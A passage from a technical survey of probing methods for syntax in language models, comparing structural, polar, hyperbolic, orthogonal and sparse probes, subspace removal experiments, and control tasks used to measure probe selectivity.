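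One of the five models, RoBERTa, learned from natural-language text. It scores 0.68 on Python, a little below the best code models, and its best dimension lies in the same range as theirs, 64 to 128. So that range can't measure how much a model has specialized in code.

### Direction and type as well as distance

The structural probe finds which words are linked, but not which word is the head or what type of link it is, such as subject or object. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024) trained a single linear map to recover all three in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*. In their Polar Probe, the distance between two words indicates whether they are linked, as in the structural probe, and the direction from one to the other indicates the link's type and which word is the head.

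They did this by adding a second loss to the usual one. Take two edges from the treebank and let $s$ and $s'$ be the differences between the word vectors at their ends. The angular loss is

$$\left(\cos(Bs, Bs') - \mathbf{1}[\text{same type}]\right)^2 ,$$

averaged over pairs of edges. It pushes edges of the same type towards the same direction and edges of different types towards right angles. After training, each type has a prototype, which is the average of its mapped edges. To classify a new edge, the probe picks the prototype whose line is closest, and the sign of the cosine shows which end is the head.

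Diego-Simón and colleagues trained their probe on the English Web Treebank, a corpus of weblogs, emails, reviews and other web text. Their combined score, the labeled attachment score (LAS), counts an edge only if the link, its direction and its type are all correct. At layer 16, the best layer for all three models they compared, their probe scored 62.9 on Llama-2-7B, 60.6 on Mistral-7B and 70.2 on the older BERT-large. On UUAS alone, their probe matched the structural probe.

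Of the map dimensions tested on Llama-2-7B, 128 gave the highest LAS. That is about 3 percent of the 4,096 dimensions in the model's vectors.

This result and the 2019 plateau measure slightly different things, because the angular loss itself requires a minimum number of dimensions. If every relation type must be perpendicular to every other, the map needs at least one dimension per type. Chi, Hewitt and Manning count 36 relations in their Universal Dependencies data, which would require at least 36 dimensions regardless of how the model's vectors were arranged. Diego-Simón and colleagues point out that a slightly non-linear classifier could separate many types in two dimensions, by their angles around a circle.

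The angular loss also conflicts with the distance loss. In *The cat chases the mouse*, exact tree distances require all four edges to be perpendicular, but the angular loss pushes *the–cat* and *the–mouse* to be parallel because both are determiner edges. If the edges satisfy the angular loss and all have length 1, the two occurrences of *the* are at squared distance 2, although their tree distance is 4. The other nine distances are still correct, and so is the minimum spanning tree. This may be why the extra objective did not lower the Polar Probe's UUAS. Distance correlation would be a better test of the conflict.

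### Why some curves fall again

Accuracy levelled off in the 2019 sweep, but it rose and then fell in the AST-Probe's sweep and also peaked in the Polar Probe's. The AST-Probe's training forces the rows of $B$ to have length 1 and to be perpendicular to one another, so the probe can't shrink an unhelpful direction. It can only keep the direction at full strength or drop it. At full width it keeps every direction, so $B$ is a rotation and leaves all distances unchanged. The probe then uses the model's raw distances, which also reflect meaning, position and everything else in the vectors. Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado give this as the reason for the bell shape. The extra directions probably hurt the distance predictions rather than the label predictions, which depend on dot products with learned vectors. Training can make a learned vector perpendicular to an unhelpful direction, so that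 the direction doesn't affect the dot product.

Each further dimension adds some syntax and some unrelated variation, both at full weight. The score peaks when the harm from the added variation begins to outweigh the benefit of the added syntax. The remaining dimensions could still contain syntax that a probe with adjustable weights could use. The AST-Probe's result therefore supports the claim that 64 to 128 dimensions work best for this probe, but it only weakly supports the paper's stronger claim that the models use no more than that many dimensions for syntax.

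The Polar Probe has no such constraint, and Diego-Simón and colleagues don't explain why its accuracy peaks. Overfitting is a plausible cause. A square map for Llama-2-7B would have 16.8 million entries, about 66 for every word in the English Web Treebank. In 2019, a square map for BERT-large had about 1.3 entries per training edge, which may be why accuracy didn't fall there. Poor optimization is another possible cause, because a learning rate and number of passes that suit a small matrix may not suit a large one. Training scores would distinguish between the two explanations, because they should keep rising with $k$ under overfitting but fall along with the test scores under poor optimization.

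### The same size of probe, different scores

So far we have varied $k$ and kept the rest of the probe fixed. Changing the training loss or the distance measure can affect parse accuracy just as much.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues' parser, which beat the structural probe by 11.1 UUAS points in English, has the same matrix $B$ but a different loss. The loss is the predicted length of the true tree minus the predicted length of the minimum spanning tree. If the true tree's edges add up to 5.2 and the minimum spanning tree's to 4.9, the loss is 0.3, and it falls to zero when the two trees are the same. The parser only has to place linked words near each other and unlinked words far apart, because the loss does not reward placing distant words at the right distance.

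This explains why the parser's distance correlation was lower than the probe's in all nine languages. When Hall Maudslay and colleagues recomputed the distances by counting edges in the predicted trees, the parser scored higher by an average of 0.0006, so the problem was in its raw distances rather than its trees.

The rank of each model was chosen by random search, along with the learning rate and dropout rate, so the parser and the probe may have ended up with different ranks. Some of the 11.1 points could come from that difference. Correct edges need far fewer dimensions than correct distances, so it would help to measure the parser's accuracy at a range of ranks. If a parser that ignores distances still needed 64 dimensions, the need for accurate distances couldn't explain that number.

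White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, kept the number of parameters the same and changed how the probe computes distance. Their most successful version uses a radial basis function, or RBF:

$$d(h_i,h_j)^2 = 2-2\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) .$$

This, together with a penalty on large or high-rank matrices, raised UUAS in all six languages White and colleagues tested, from 58.0 to 62.8 in English and from 48.5 to 57.0 in Tamil. Distance correlation rose in three languages and fell in three. They conclude that BERT encodes at least part of its syntax non-linearly.

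Their scores don't support that conclusion. In the formula, $d$ always increases when $\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert$ increases, so the RBF never changes the order of the distances. The minimum spanning tree and the Spearman correlation depend only on that order. If we put the matrix from a trained RBF probe into an ordinary structural probe, we get the same trees and scores. A linear map with the higher UUAS therefore already existed, but the usual training had not found it.

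The RBF kernel has its effect during training, because its squared distance can never exceed 2. The probe therefore cannot fit long tree distances and learns little from distant pairs. White and colleagues suggest that this focus on nearby words improves UUAS but weakens distance correlation. The parser shows much the same trade-off. White and colleagues' polynomial kernel, which can change the order of the distances, raised UUAS in two languages and lowered it in four.

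Hyperbolic probes change the geometry. The volume of a ball grows exponentially with its radius in hyperbolic space, but only as a power of the radius in Euclidean space. The number of nodes in a branching tree also grows exponentially with depth, so a tree fits into fewer hyperbolic dimensions with less crowding. In *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2021) map each word vector to 64 dimensions and then into a Poincaré ball, a model of hyperbolic space in which distances grow rapidly towards the edge. The distance between two words then depends on where they lie in the ball as well as on the difference between their vectors, which allows a richer family of distances than any function of $\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert$.

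Their table sets the 64-dimensional hyperbolic probe beside the 2019 scores, which came from square matrices:

| Word vectors | UUAS, Euclidean, full width | UUAS, hyperbolic, 64 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo layer 0 (no context) | 26.8 | 25.8 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 77.0 | 79.8 |
| BERT-base layer 7 | 79.8 | 83.7 |
| BERT-large layer 15 | 82.5 | 85.1 |
| BERT-large layer 16 | 81.7 | 85.9 |

For BERT-base, the hyperbolic probe has about 53,000 parameters, an eleventh as many as the square matrix, but scores 3.9 points higher. It has no advantage on ELMo's context-free vectors, which suggests that it isn't simply better at learning to parse. When Chen and colleagues gradually reduced the curvature of the space to zero, its scores fell to those of the Euclidean probe.

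They also varied the probe's rank on layer 7 of BERT-base. The hyperbolic probe's lead over the Euclidean probe was largest at low ranks, and its accuracy stopped rising at about 64 dimensions. They suggest that BERT may have an intrinsic syntactic subspace of about that size. The low-rank results complicate this idea, because they mean that the number of dimensions needed for a given accuracy depends on the probe's geometry. The plateau is better evidence for it. If 64 dimensions were needed only because Euclidean space is too crowded, the hyperbolic probe should level off at a much lower rank, since hyperbolic space has more room.

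*Hyperbolic Embedding for Finding Syntax in BERT* (Auyespek, Mach and Assylbekov, 2021), a smaller study that used plain hyperbolic distances instead of squared ones, found less of an advantage. The hyperbolic probes beat the structural probe at low dimensions, but the results became more similar above 16 dimensions. At their best settings, the structural probe had a UUAS of 79.2 and the hyperbolic probes between 78.5 and 78.8, though the hyperbolic probes had better distance correlations (0.84 against 0.81). Results for Chen and colleagues' mapping, trained without squaring, dipped at 16 and 32 dimensions. A wider probe can always copy a narrower one here too, so the dip probably reflects a training problem and is weak evidence about BERT.

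### Which ranks researchers use

The sweeps put the best or sufficient rank in a narrow range:

| Sweep | Models | Width | Where accuracy peaks or levels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hewitt and Manning | ELMo, BERT-base, BERT-large | 768 or 1,024 | 64 or 128 |
| Chi, Hewitt and Manning | Multilingual BERT | 768 | about 64 or 128 |
| Chen and colleagues (hyperbolic) | BERT-base | 768 | about 64 |
| Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado | Four code models, RoBERTa | 768 | 64 to 128, then falls |
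| Diego-Simón and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 4,096 | 128 |

Llama-2-7B is more than five times as wide as BERT-base, but its best rank is at most twice as high. If syntax took up a fixed share of a model's dimensions, we would expect Llama-2-7B's best rank to be several hundred. The evidence so far therefore favours a roughly constant number of dimensions, but it includes only one wide model, whose probe also had to separate relation types.

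Results on English web text also partly answer whether sentence length sets the rank. Sentences in the English Web Treebank average about 15 words, so an exact fit for a typical sentence takes only 14 dimensions, far fewer than 128. But the distance loss there averages over all pairs of words, and long sentences contribute most of the pairs, since a 40-word sentence has 780 pairs compared with 105 for a 15-word sentence. Longer sentences could therefore still account for some of the extra dimensions.

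Many recent studies fix $k$ in advance, at 64 in the two 2026 papers from the first section and at 256 in the work of Agarwal and colleagues (2025). A fixed rank lets researchers probe many models and layers with little compute, but the probe still grows with the model's dimension. With 64 rows, it has 49,152 entries on BERT-base and 262,144 on a model with 4,096 dimensions. A fixed rank can also distort comparisons between models. If one model's accuracy levels off at 64 dimensions and another's at 128, a cap of 64 lowers only the second model's score, and the resulting gap looks like a difference in syntactic knowledge. Rerunning the probe on each model's best layer at ranks 128 and 256 would be enough to check for this.

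## Which dimensions carry the tree: orthogonal and sparse probes

A rank sweep shows that a probe with 64 rows parses about as well as one with 1,024. It doesn't show which directions matter or how much each contributes, and it requires a new training run for every rank. With the orthogonal probe of Limisiewicz and Mareček, a single training run determines the number of dimensions. The probe can also use one set of axes for several tasks, so we can check whether syntax shares dimensions with word meaning or word order.

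### A rotation and a list of weights

The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a product of three simpler ones, $B = UDV^\top$. For a square probe, $V^\top$ rotates the word vectors onto new axes, $D$ multiplies each new coordinate by its own number, and $U$ rotates the result. Let $x = h_i - h_j$ be the difference between two word vectors. Then

$$\lVert UDV^\top x\rVert^2 = x^\top V D\,U^\top U\,D V^\top x = x^\top V D^2 V^\top x = \lVert DV^\top x\rVert^2 .$$

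$U$ cancels, like any rotation of the mapped space. Limisiewicz and Mareček drop $U$ and train the other two parts directly. If $v_r$ is the $r$th column of $V$ and $\sigma_r$ is the scaling weight for that direction, the predicted distance is

$$d(h_i,h_j)^2 = \sum_r \sigma_r^2\,\bigl(v_r\cdot(h_i-h_j)\bigr)^2 .$$

A direction with a weight of zero has no effect, so the rank is the number of nonzero weights.

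Suppose word vectors have two coordinates and tree distance depends only on their sum. The ordinary probe is the single row (1, 1), which uses both coordinates. After a rotation of 45 degrees, the direction (1, 1)/√2 has a weight of √2 and the direction (1, −1)/√2 has a weight of 0. The probe therefore uses only one dimension, whereas counting the original coordinates would give two.

A probe on BERT needs the rotation as well as the weights. When Limisiewicz and Mareček trained only the weights, on the model's own coordinates, the correlation with true tree distances was .513, compared with .842 when they trained the rotation and weights together.

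Gradient descent would not keep $V$ a rotation by itself, so they add a penalty to the loss:

$$\lambda_O\left(\lVert V^\top V-I\rVert_F^2+\lVert VV^\top-I\rVert_F^2\right).$$

The double bars with the subscript $F$ mean the sum of the squared entries. The entries of $V^\top V$ are the dot products of the columns of $V$, so the penalty is zero only when every column has length 1 and is perpendicular to the rest. Without the penalty, $V$ could stretch vectors itself, and a small weight would no longer mean an unimportant direction. This is a soft constraint, which discourages departures from a rotation but doesn't rule them out. Limisiewicz and Mareček set $\lambda_O$ to 0.05 and found that values ten times larger or smaller gave the same results.

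The orthogonal probe is as expressive as an ordinary square probe, even though it has 524,800 free parameters (523,776 for the rotation and 1,024 weights) instead of 1,048,576. The 523,776 missing parameters belong to $U$, which never affects the distances. The two probes also score similarly on BERT-large, with a UUAS of 82.5 for the orthogonal probe and 82.3 for the ordinary one.

Even without a sparsity penalty, most of the weights shrink to between 10⁻⁴⁰ and 10⁻³⁰, so the number of weights above the threshold is nearly the same for any threshold from 10⁻³⁰ to 10⁻³. To reduce this number further, Limisiewicz and Mareček add an L1 penalty, $\lambda_S\sum_r|\sigma_r|$. Halving a weight halves its penalty but quarters its contribution to the distance, because the distance contains the weight squared. A small weight therefore adds more to the penalty than it improves the fit, and it falls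 to zero, while a large one stays nonzero if it improves the fit enough.

Hernández López and colleagues adopted the idea of an orthogonality penalty for their AST-Probe but not the scaling weights, so they still had to sweep over dimensions to find the best one.

### Why not decompose an ordinary probe?

Limisiewicz and Mareček argue that they could not compare tasks by training an ordinary probe and decomposing it afterwards, even though the two probes are mathematically equivalent. An ordinary probe trained on several tasks at once has one set of singular values (the entries of $D$) for all of them, so we can't tell which task uses a given dimension. Probes trained separately have different rotations, so dimension 12 of one does not correspond to dimension 12 of another. The orthogonal probe avoids both problems by sharing $V$ between tasks and giving each task its own weights.

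This reply is good for comparisons but not for counts. With a single task, the singular values of $B$ are the scaling weights, so one could also penalize their sum in an ordinary probe.

Principal angles between subspaces are another way to compare separately trained probes. *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* used them to compare languages. *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026) averages the squared cosines of the angles to compare several kinds of meaning in Llama3-8B. The subspaces are largely disjoint, except that those for spatial and ordinal relations overlap.

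Sharing a rotation also assumes that two tasks either share an axis completely or don't share it at all, because every task must use the same axes. In general, subspaces can meet at any angle, and the ones for different languages met at 54 to 62 degrees on average. A joint orthogonal probe can't represent intermediate angles, so it has to find the best arrangement without them. We can judge the assumption only by how much accuracy the probe loses.

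Limisiewicz and Mareček note, crediting a reviewer, that their loss has the disadvantage of not being convex, so gradient descent may settle on a solution that isn't the best one. They contrast this with the ordinary structural probe, whose loss is convex in $A=B^\top B$ when the rank has no cap, because each predicted distance is a linear function of $A$. The ordinary loss isn't convex in $B$, however. If $B$ is a single number $b$ and the target distance is 1, the loss $|1-b^2|$ is 0 at $b=1$ and $b=-1$ but 1 at the midpoint, $b=0$. The disadvantage seems minor in practice, since their probe's distance correlation matched the ordinary probe's and had a standard deviation of about .001 over six runs.

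### The number of dimensions depends on the tolerance

Limisiewicz and Mareček trained their probes on all 24 layers of BERT-large, using the English Web Treebank. Besides tree distance and depth, they probed for two other structures. One is the hierarchy of word meanings in WordNet, a lexical database in which general terms such as *animal* stand above specific ones such as *dog*. The other is word order, where "depth" is a word's position in the sentence and "distance" is the difference between two positions. Each cell below gives the number of dimensions in use, with the correlation between true and predicted values in brackets:

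| Task | No L1 penalty | $\lambda_S$ = 0.005 | $\lambda_S$ = 0.05 | $\lambda_S$ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree distance | 189 (.842) | 76 (.835) | 21 (.784) | 14 (.746) |
| Tree depth | 137 (.858) | 26 (.856) | 2 (.832) | 1 (.822) |
| WordNet distance | 263 (.805) | 92 (.792) | 60 (.756) | 52 (.737) |
| WordNet depth | 19 (.884) | 19 (.875) | 11 (.852) | 10 (.836) |
| Distance in the sentence | 98 (.979) | 38 (.978) | 14 (.975) | 11 (.970) |
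| Position in the sentence | 20 (.983) | 11 (.982) | 6 (.981) | 3 (.981) |

The dimension of syntax in BERT-large depends on how much loss in correlation we accept, so anyone who reports a single number has chosen a tolerance, whether or not they mention it. If we accept a loss of .01, 76 dimensions are enough for tree distance and 26 for depth. If we accept a loss of .06, 21 are enough for distance and 1 for depth.

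The curve also differs between distance and depth, as expected from the geometry of trees. Any list of depths fits on a line, so one dimension could in principle represent depth perfectly, whereas exact distances need one dimension per edge. A single direction in BERT-large reaches a correlation of .822 with depth. Some of this correlation may come from word class, since verbs tend to be near the root and determiners far from it.

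Training kept 189 dimensions, but clearly not all of them are necessary, since reducing them to 76 lowers the score by only .007. The excess is starker for word order. Distance in the sentence is the tree distance of a chain, so one dimension can already give a perfect correlation, yet training kept 98, presumably because exact distances lower the loss.

The correlations at high penalties are probably too low, because an L1 penalty also shrinks the weights it keeps, and this can distort the distances. Correlation may therefore rise faster with the number of dimensions than the table suggests. Retraining the probe without the penalty on only the 21 surviving dimensions would show how well they can do.

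These results also help show how distance correlation varies with rank, which the 2019 sweep left open because Hewitt and Manning plotted only edge accuracy. Here 76 dimensions give almost the full distance correlation, and edge accuracy in the 2019 sweep levelled off at a similar rank, between 64 and 128. The treebank and the training differ, so the agreement is only rough.

### Concentrated and dispersed information

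Subspaces of the same size can differ in whether they concentrate information in a few essential directions or spread it over all of them. Limisiewicz and Mareček tested this by dropping some of the selected dimensions at random. To drop a quarter, for instance, they split the dimensions into four random groups, removed each group in turn and averaged the four correlations.

| Task | All selected dimensions | 25% dropped | 33% dropped | 50% dropped |
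|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree distance | .842 | .800 | .781 | .741 |
| Tree depth | .858 | .783 | .758 | .700 |
| WordNet distance | .805 | .768 | .755 | .722 |
| Position in the sentence | .983 | .760 | .686 | .526 |

Performance drops most for position, which suggests that a few directions encode most of the positional information. This agrees with the sparsity results, where three dimensions were enough for position. Performance drops least for WordNet distance, which also kept the most dimensions under the L1 penalty. Tree depth is more concentrated than tree distance on both tests.

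A randomly chosen half of the 189 dimensions for tree distance gives a correlation of .741. The probe trained with the strongest L1 penalty reaches .746 with 14 dimensions. The comparison slightly favors the sparse probe, because only it could adjust to its few dimensions during training. Still, a gap this large in the number of dimensions means that the 189 are far from equally useful.

### Which structures share dimensions

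To compare structures, Limisiewicz and Mareček trained one probe on all the tasks together, with a shared rotation that forced the tasks onto common axes. On layer 16, this probe kept 126 dimensions for tree distance and 62 for depth, fewer than the separately trained probes kept. Joint training lowered the best correlations only slightly, from .842 to .832 for distance and from .858 to .852 for depth.

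The last column below gives the expected overlap, calculated as if each task's dimensions were chosen at random from the 1,024.

| Pair of tasks | Dimensions used | Shared | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree distance and tree depth | 126 and 62 | 48 | 8 |
| Tree distance and distance in the sentence | 126 and 70 | 23 | 9 |
| WordNet distance and distance in the sentence | 131 and 70 | 7 | 9 |
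| Tree distance and WordNet distance | 126 and 131 | 0 | 16 |
| Tree depth and WordNet depth | 62 and 20 | 0 | 1 |

It makes sense that the dimensions for tree depth and tree distance overlap, because a word's depth is its distance from the root. About a fifth of the dimensions for tree distance are also used for word order. This is unsurprising too, since many dependency edges link neighbouring words and position therefore helps to predict them.

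The lack of overlap between syntax and WordNet is more striking. For the two distance tasks, random choice would have produced about 16 shared dimensions. For the two depth tasks, finding no overlap means little, because we would expect only one shared dimension by chance. The separation also holds at layer 6, where WordNet correlations peak, but it is weaker in the first layer and almost disappears in the last.

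This result is limited evidence that BERT keeps grammar and meaning apart. Limisiewicz and Mareček claim only that these two structures are encoded separately, and they accept that other annotations might reveal an overlap. The all-or-nothing axes are another reason for caution. The result shows that the structures can be separated in BERT's vectors with almost no loss of accuracy, but the best subspaces for each task alone might not be orthogonal.

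Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, found a less tidy separation in whole-sentence vectors from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model with 671 billion parameters. They averaged the vectors of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech to get a syntactic direction, and the vectors of a sentence's translations into six languages to get a semantic one. Removing the semantic direction from a sentence's vector had no significant effect on its similarity to sentences with the same syntax, but removing the syntactic direction affected measures of meaning more strongly. If syntax and meaning occupied perpendicular subspaces, we would expect removing either one not to affect the other. But sentence meaning is much broader than a WordNet hierarchy, so the two findings don't contradict each other.

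The orthogonal probe can also compare languages. Limisiewicz and Mareček (2021), in *Examining Cross-lingual Contextual Embeddings with Orthogonal Structural Probes*, trained probes on multilingual BERT for nine languages. When all the languages shared both the rotation and the weights, the distance correlation fell by .015 on average and by .039 for Chinese. When they shared only the weights and kept separate rotations, the average drop was zero to three decimal places. So the same weights, and hence the same number of dimensions, work for all nine languages.

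Limisiewicz and Mareček take this to suggest that the languages' representations have the same shape up to a rotation. The evidence for that is fairly weak, because each rotation has 294,528 free parameters and is trained on parsed sentences in its own language, so nothing requires it to match French nouns with Chinese nouns. Using separate rotations also lowers accuracy when data are scarce. With no parsed Chinese sentences, a probe with a separate rotation attaches 34 percent of Chinese words to the right head, compared with 53 percent for the fully shared probe. With 1,000 sentences, the probe with a separate rotation is more accurate, at 61 percent compared with 57.

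### The smallest subspace for a label

Trees are only part of syntax. Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, looked for the smallest subspace that encodes each of three simpler properties:

- the part of speech of a word, from 45 tags
- the type of the relation between two linked words, from 45 labels
- which word is the head of a given word

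They project the word vectors onto $d$ dimensions and train a small neural network with one hidden layer on the result. They try every $d$ from 1 to 32, then larger powers of two, and report the smallest $d$ whose accuracy is within 5 points of the best. Because the network is non-linear, it can use information stored in almost any form, so $d$ should reflect where the information is rather than how simply the model encodes it.

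For BERT-base and ELMo on the Penn Treebank, the numbers are small:

| Vectors | Part of speech | Relation type | Head |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo layer 1 | 5 (93%) | 3 (93%) | 13 (84%) |
| ELMo layer 2 | 6 (93%) | 4 (92%) | 21 (79%) |
| BERT-base layer 1 | 5 (84%) | 6 (88%) | 17 (71%) |
| BERT-base layer 4 | 6 (88%) | 5 (90%) | 13 (77%) |
| BERT-base layer 8 | 7 (88%) | 5 (90%) | 13 (81%) |
| BERT-base layer 12 | 10 (85%) | 6 (88%) | 20 (76%) |

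Each cell gives the number of dimensions and the accuracy. The probes need two to five times as many dimensions to find a word's head as to name the relation between them, so links between words are encoded less compactly than categories. The probes were less accurate on an untrained BERT than on the trained one, and at layer 1 they needed 14 dimensions for parts of speech rather than 5.

The 13 dimensions for heads and the 64 or more for a structural probe don't conflict. The network only has to pick out one head for each word, by whatever non-linear rule works, while the structural probe has to fit the distances between all pairs of words with a linear map. The counts also depend on the tolerance. A tolerance of .05 in correlation would leave the orthogonal probe with one dimension for tree depth and between 21 and 76 for tree distance.

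A powerful network could also make the subspaces look smaller than they are, since in principle it could separate 45 tags along a single line. Hernandez and Andreas checked this by training a linear classifier with the same number of dimensions. Its accuracy was within a point of the network's on parts of speech, but 2 to 10 points lower on heads. So the low dimension counts for parts of speech don't depend on using a non-linear network, but those for heads partly do.

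Some of the subspaces are nested. Hernandez and Andreas first found a subspace of at most 10 dimensions for all parts of speech, then searched only inside it for a smaller one that distinguishes types of noun (singular or plural, common or proper). In many layers they found one about half the size, and they found the same for verb forms. They found no small noun subspace in layers 0, 1 and 4 of BERT. The test uses a fixed threshold of 95 percent accuracy and gives every word outside the category the same "not applicable" tag. A probe could meet this threshold for a rare category while mislabeling most of its members, so the test is more convincing for nouns than for small groups such as present-tense verbs.

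A low-dimensional subspace can still draw on many neurons. Hernandez and Andreas removed neurons one at a time from a 10-dimensional probe, always choosing the one whose removal did the least harm. For parts of speech, they could cut BERT's 768 neurons to 512 without a significant loss of accuracy, but for relation types, accuracy began to fall immediately. A better search might find a smaller set. *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell, 2020) found that most of the grammatical attributes it tested in 36 languages are each reliably encoded by a few neurons. A few neurons may be enough to identify an attribute even if many others also carry it.

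### Removing a subspace

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test for this, Hernandez and Andreas removed subspaces from BERT's last layer and looked at how its predictions changed. They used sentences such as *The author that the senators hurt is okay*, in which the verb must agree with *author*, not the nearer noun *senators*. They hid either the subject or the main verb and compared the probabilities BERT gave the correct and incorrect forms.

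Removing the four-dimensional noun subspace made BERT worse at choosing between *author* and *authors* but had little effect on its choice of verb form. Removing the three-dimensional verb subspace made it worse at choosing the verb form but had little effect on its choice of noun. Neither removal greatly changed the probability BERT gave to the right part of speech. The total probability of nouns in the subject position fell from .85 to .82 without the noun subspace, and that of verbs in the verb position fell from .54 to .50 without the verb subspace. Each removal took away less than 1 percent of the dimensions, and its narrow effect is good evidence that BERT uses those particular directions.

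BERT also encodes information about nouns and verbs outside these small subspaces. Hernandez and Andreas repeated the experiment with iterative nullspace projection, a method that keeps removing directions until no linear classifier can predict the tags. The probability of verbs in the verb position then fell to .38, and that of nouns in the subject position to .74. The smallest subspace a probe needs can thus be much smaller than the full set of directions that encode the information.

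The experiment covers forms of nouns and verbs in three sets of 13 sentences, each with four variants, and removes information just before BERT makes its prediction. It does not remove the subspace for tree distance, so it can't show that BERT uses the tree. A model with a good tree probe may also not do well on tests of grammar. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) compared 32 open-weight models and found that syntactic features extracted by probing did not predict the models' performance on targeted tests of English syntax.

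## Control tasks and selectivity

The dimension counts so far come from trained probes, so they may partly reflect what the probes learned. If a model's vectors preserve the whole sentence, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from them that it could learn from the sentence itself. The Stanford NLP Group's *Designing and Interpreting Probes* gives the analogy of a camera. We can train a network to label its photos, but that doesn't mean the camera has learned to recognize what is in them.

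The same essay gives a toy example of a language with three parts of speech, Q, R and S. A model marks each word with one of only two symbols, so it can't distinguish all three. If the model's output also identifies each word, a probe can memorize that one word is an R and another an S, and so score well on a distinction the model didn't make.

The 2019 structural probe experiments used the same task with vectors from untrained networks. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, instead kept the original vectors and replaced the task with one that has random answers.

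### A random answer for each word type

A control task has the same inputs and the same possible outputs as a linguistic task. Each word type $v$ in the vocabulary draws a behaviour $C(v)$ at random, once, and keeps it in every context. The correct answers for a sentence $x_1, \dots, x_T$ are then

$$\text{control}(x_1,\dots,x_T) = \bigl(C(x_1),\dots,C(x_T)\bigr).$$

The control task's answers are random, so no language model can have learned them from text. But a probe can learn them if it can identify a word from its vector, because each word's behaviour never changes. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the linguistic task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe with 97 percent accuracy on real tags and 70 percent on random ones has a selectivity of 27 percentage points.

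For part-of-speech tagging, the behaviour assigned to each word is one of the treebank's 45 tags. *Flight*, for example, might be tagged as a preposition in every sentence. Hewitt and Liang sample the tags in proportion to their frequency in real text.

Head prediction is less straightforward. The correct answer is the position of a word's head, so the possible answers depend on how long the sentence is. Hewitt and Liang use three behaviours that make sense at any length, each with the same probability: attach to self, attach to the first word, or attach to the last word. One possible draw for the example sentence from the first section looks like this:

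| Word | True head | Random behaviour | Control answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **We** | took | attach to last | flight |
| **took** | none (the root) | attach to self | took |
| **the** | flight | attach to first | We |
| **morning** | flight | attach to self | morning |
| **flight** | took | attach to first | We |

In *Take the morning train*, the same draw would attach *the* to *Take* and *morning* to itself. The control answers do not form a tree, but they don't need to, because Hewitt and Liang score each word's head separately. They do not score the root.

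### The highest possible control score

A probe can't memorize the behaviour of a word it has never seen. If a share $s$ of the test tokens belongs to types from the training data, and a probe guesses the rest correctly with probability $c$, the best expected score is

$$s + (1-s)\,c .$$

Suppose the training data consist of *The dog chased the cat* and *A cat saw the bird*, and the test sentence is *A mouse chased the bird*. Four of the five test words, all but *mouse*, appear in training, so $s$ is 80 percent.

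In the training sentences, 40 percent of the words are determiners, 40 percent nouns and 20 percent verbs. The best guess for the random tag of *mouse* is therefore right 40 percent of the time, and the ceiling is 80 + 0.2 × 40 = 88 percent. For heads, *mouse* is neither first nor last, so the three behaviours give three different answers. A guess is right a third of the time, which makes the ceiling about 86.7 percent.

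On the real tagging task, a probe could still tag *mouse* correctly, because its vector may resemble those of other nouns. A probe could thus memorize every word it sees and still have a selectivity of 12 points on this test sentence. This effect is small in Hewitt and Liang's data. Their results imply that one probe scored 95.5 on the tagging control task, so the ceiling on control accuracy must be at least about that high.

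It matters much more when training and test data share few words. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count characters, has no word types in common between its training and test data, and argues that control tasks don't apply in that case. This is consistent with the formula, which gives a ceiling equal to the guessing rate when $s = 0$.

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, computed selectivity for probes that predict how common a word or short word sequence is, with no overlap between training and test items. They scored the probes by $R^2$, the share of variation that the predictions explain, which is negative when a probe does worse than always guessing the average. The control probes had negative scores, so subtracting them made selectivity higher than the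 real probe's own score, and for some tasks higher than 1. Selectivity computed this way does not measure how much a probe would rely on memorization if training and test items overlapped.

### Results on ELMo's first layer

Hewitt and Liang trained their probes on ELMo's layer 1, using the 39,832 training sentences of the Penn Treebank, and report accuracy on the development set. They compared four kinds of probe:

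- The linear probe scores all 45 tags at once with $Ah_i + b$, where $A$ is a matrix and $b$ a list of constants.
- The bilinear probe scores each word $j$ as a possible head of word $i$ with $h_j^\top A h_i$.
- MLP-1 is a multilayer perceptron, a small neural network, with one hidden layer. It computes $W_2\,g(W_1 h_i)$, where $g$ sets negative numbers to zero. For heads, its input is the pair of vectors $h_j$ and $h_i$, and its output is a single score for the pair.
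- MLP-2 has two hidden layers.

The default hidden size is 1,000, with no further limits on the probe:

| Task and probe | Accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tags, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Tags, MLP-1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Tags, MLP-2 | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Heads, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Heads, MLP-1 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Heads, MLP-2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

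The MLPs score about the same as the linear probe on real tags but more than 20 points higher on random tags. An MLP's extra 0.1 points on real tags are therefore poor evidence that ELMo encodes tags non-linearly, since a probe that memorizes this well could have gained them without such an encoding.

The paper's text and results table disagree on the selectivity of two head probes. The text gives 16.7 for the default bilinear probe and 1.3 for MLP-2, but the table lists those figures for the versions trained with dropout, a method described below. The accuracies support the table, because the default bilinear probe scores 89.0 on the real task and 82.4 on the control task, a difference of 6.6. The default bilinear probe is therefore about 7 points more selective than MLP-1, not 17, and it memorizes random heads rather well.

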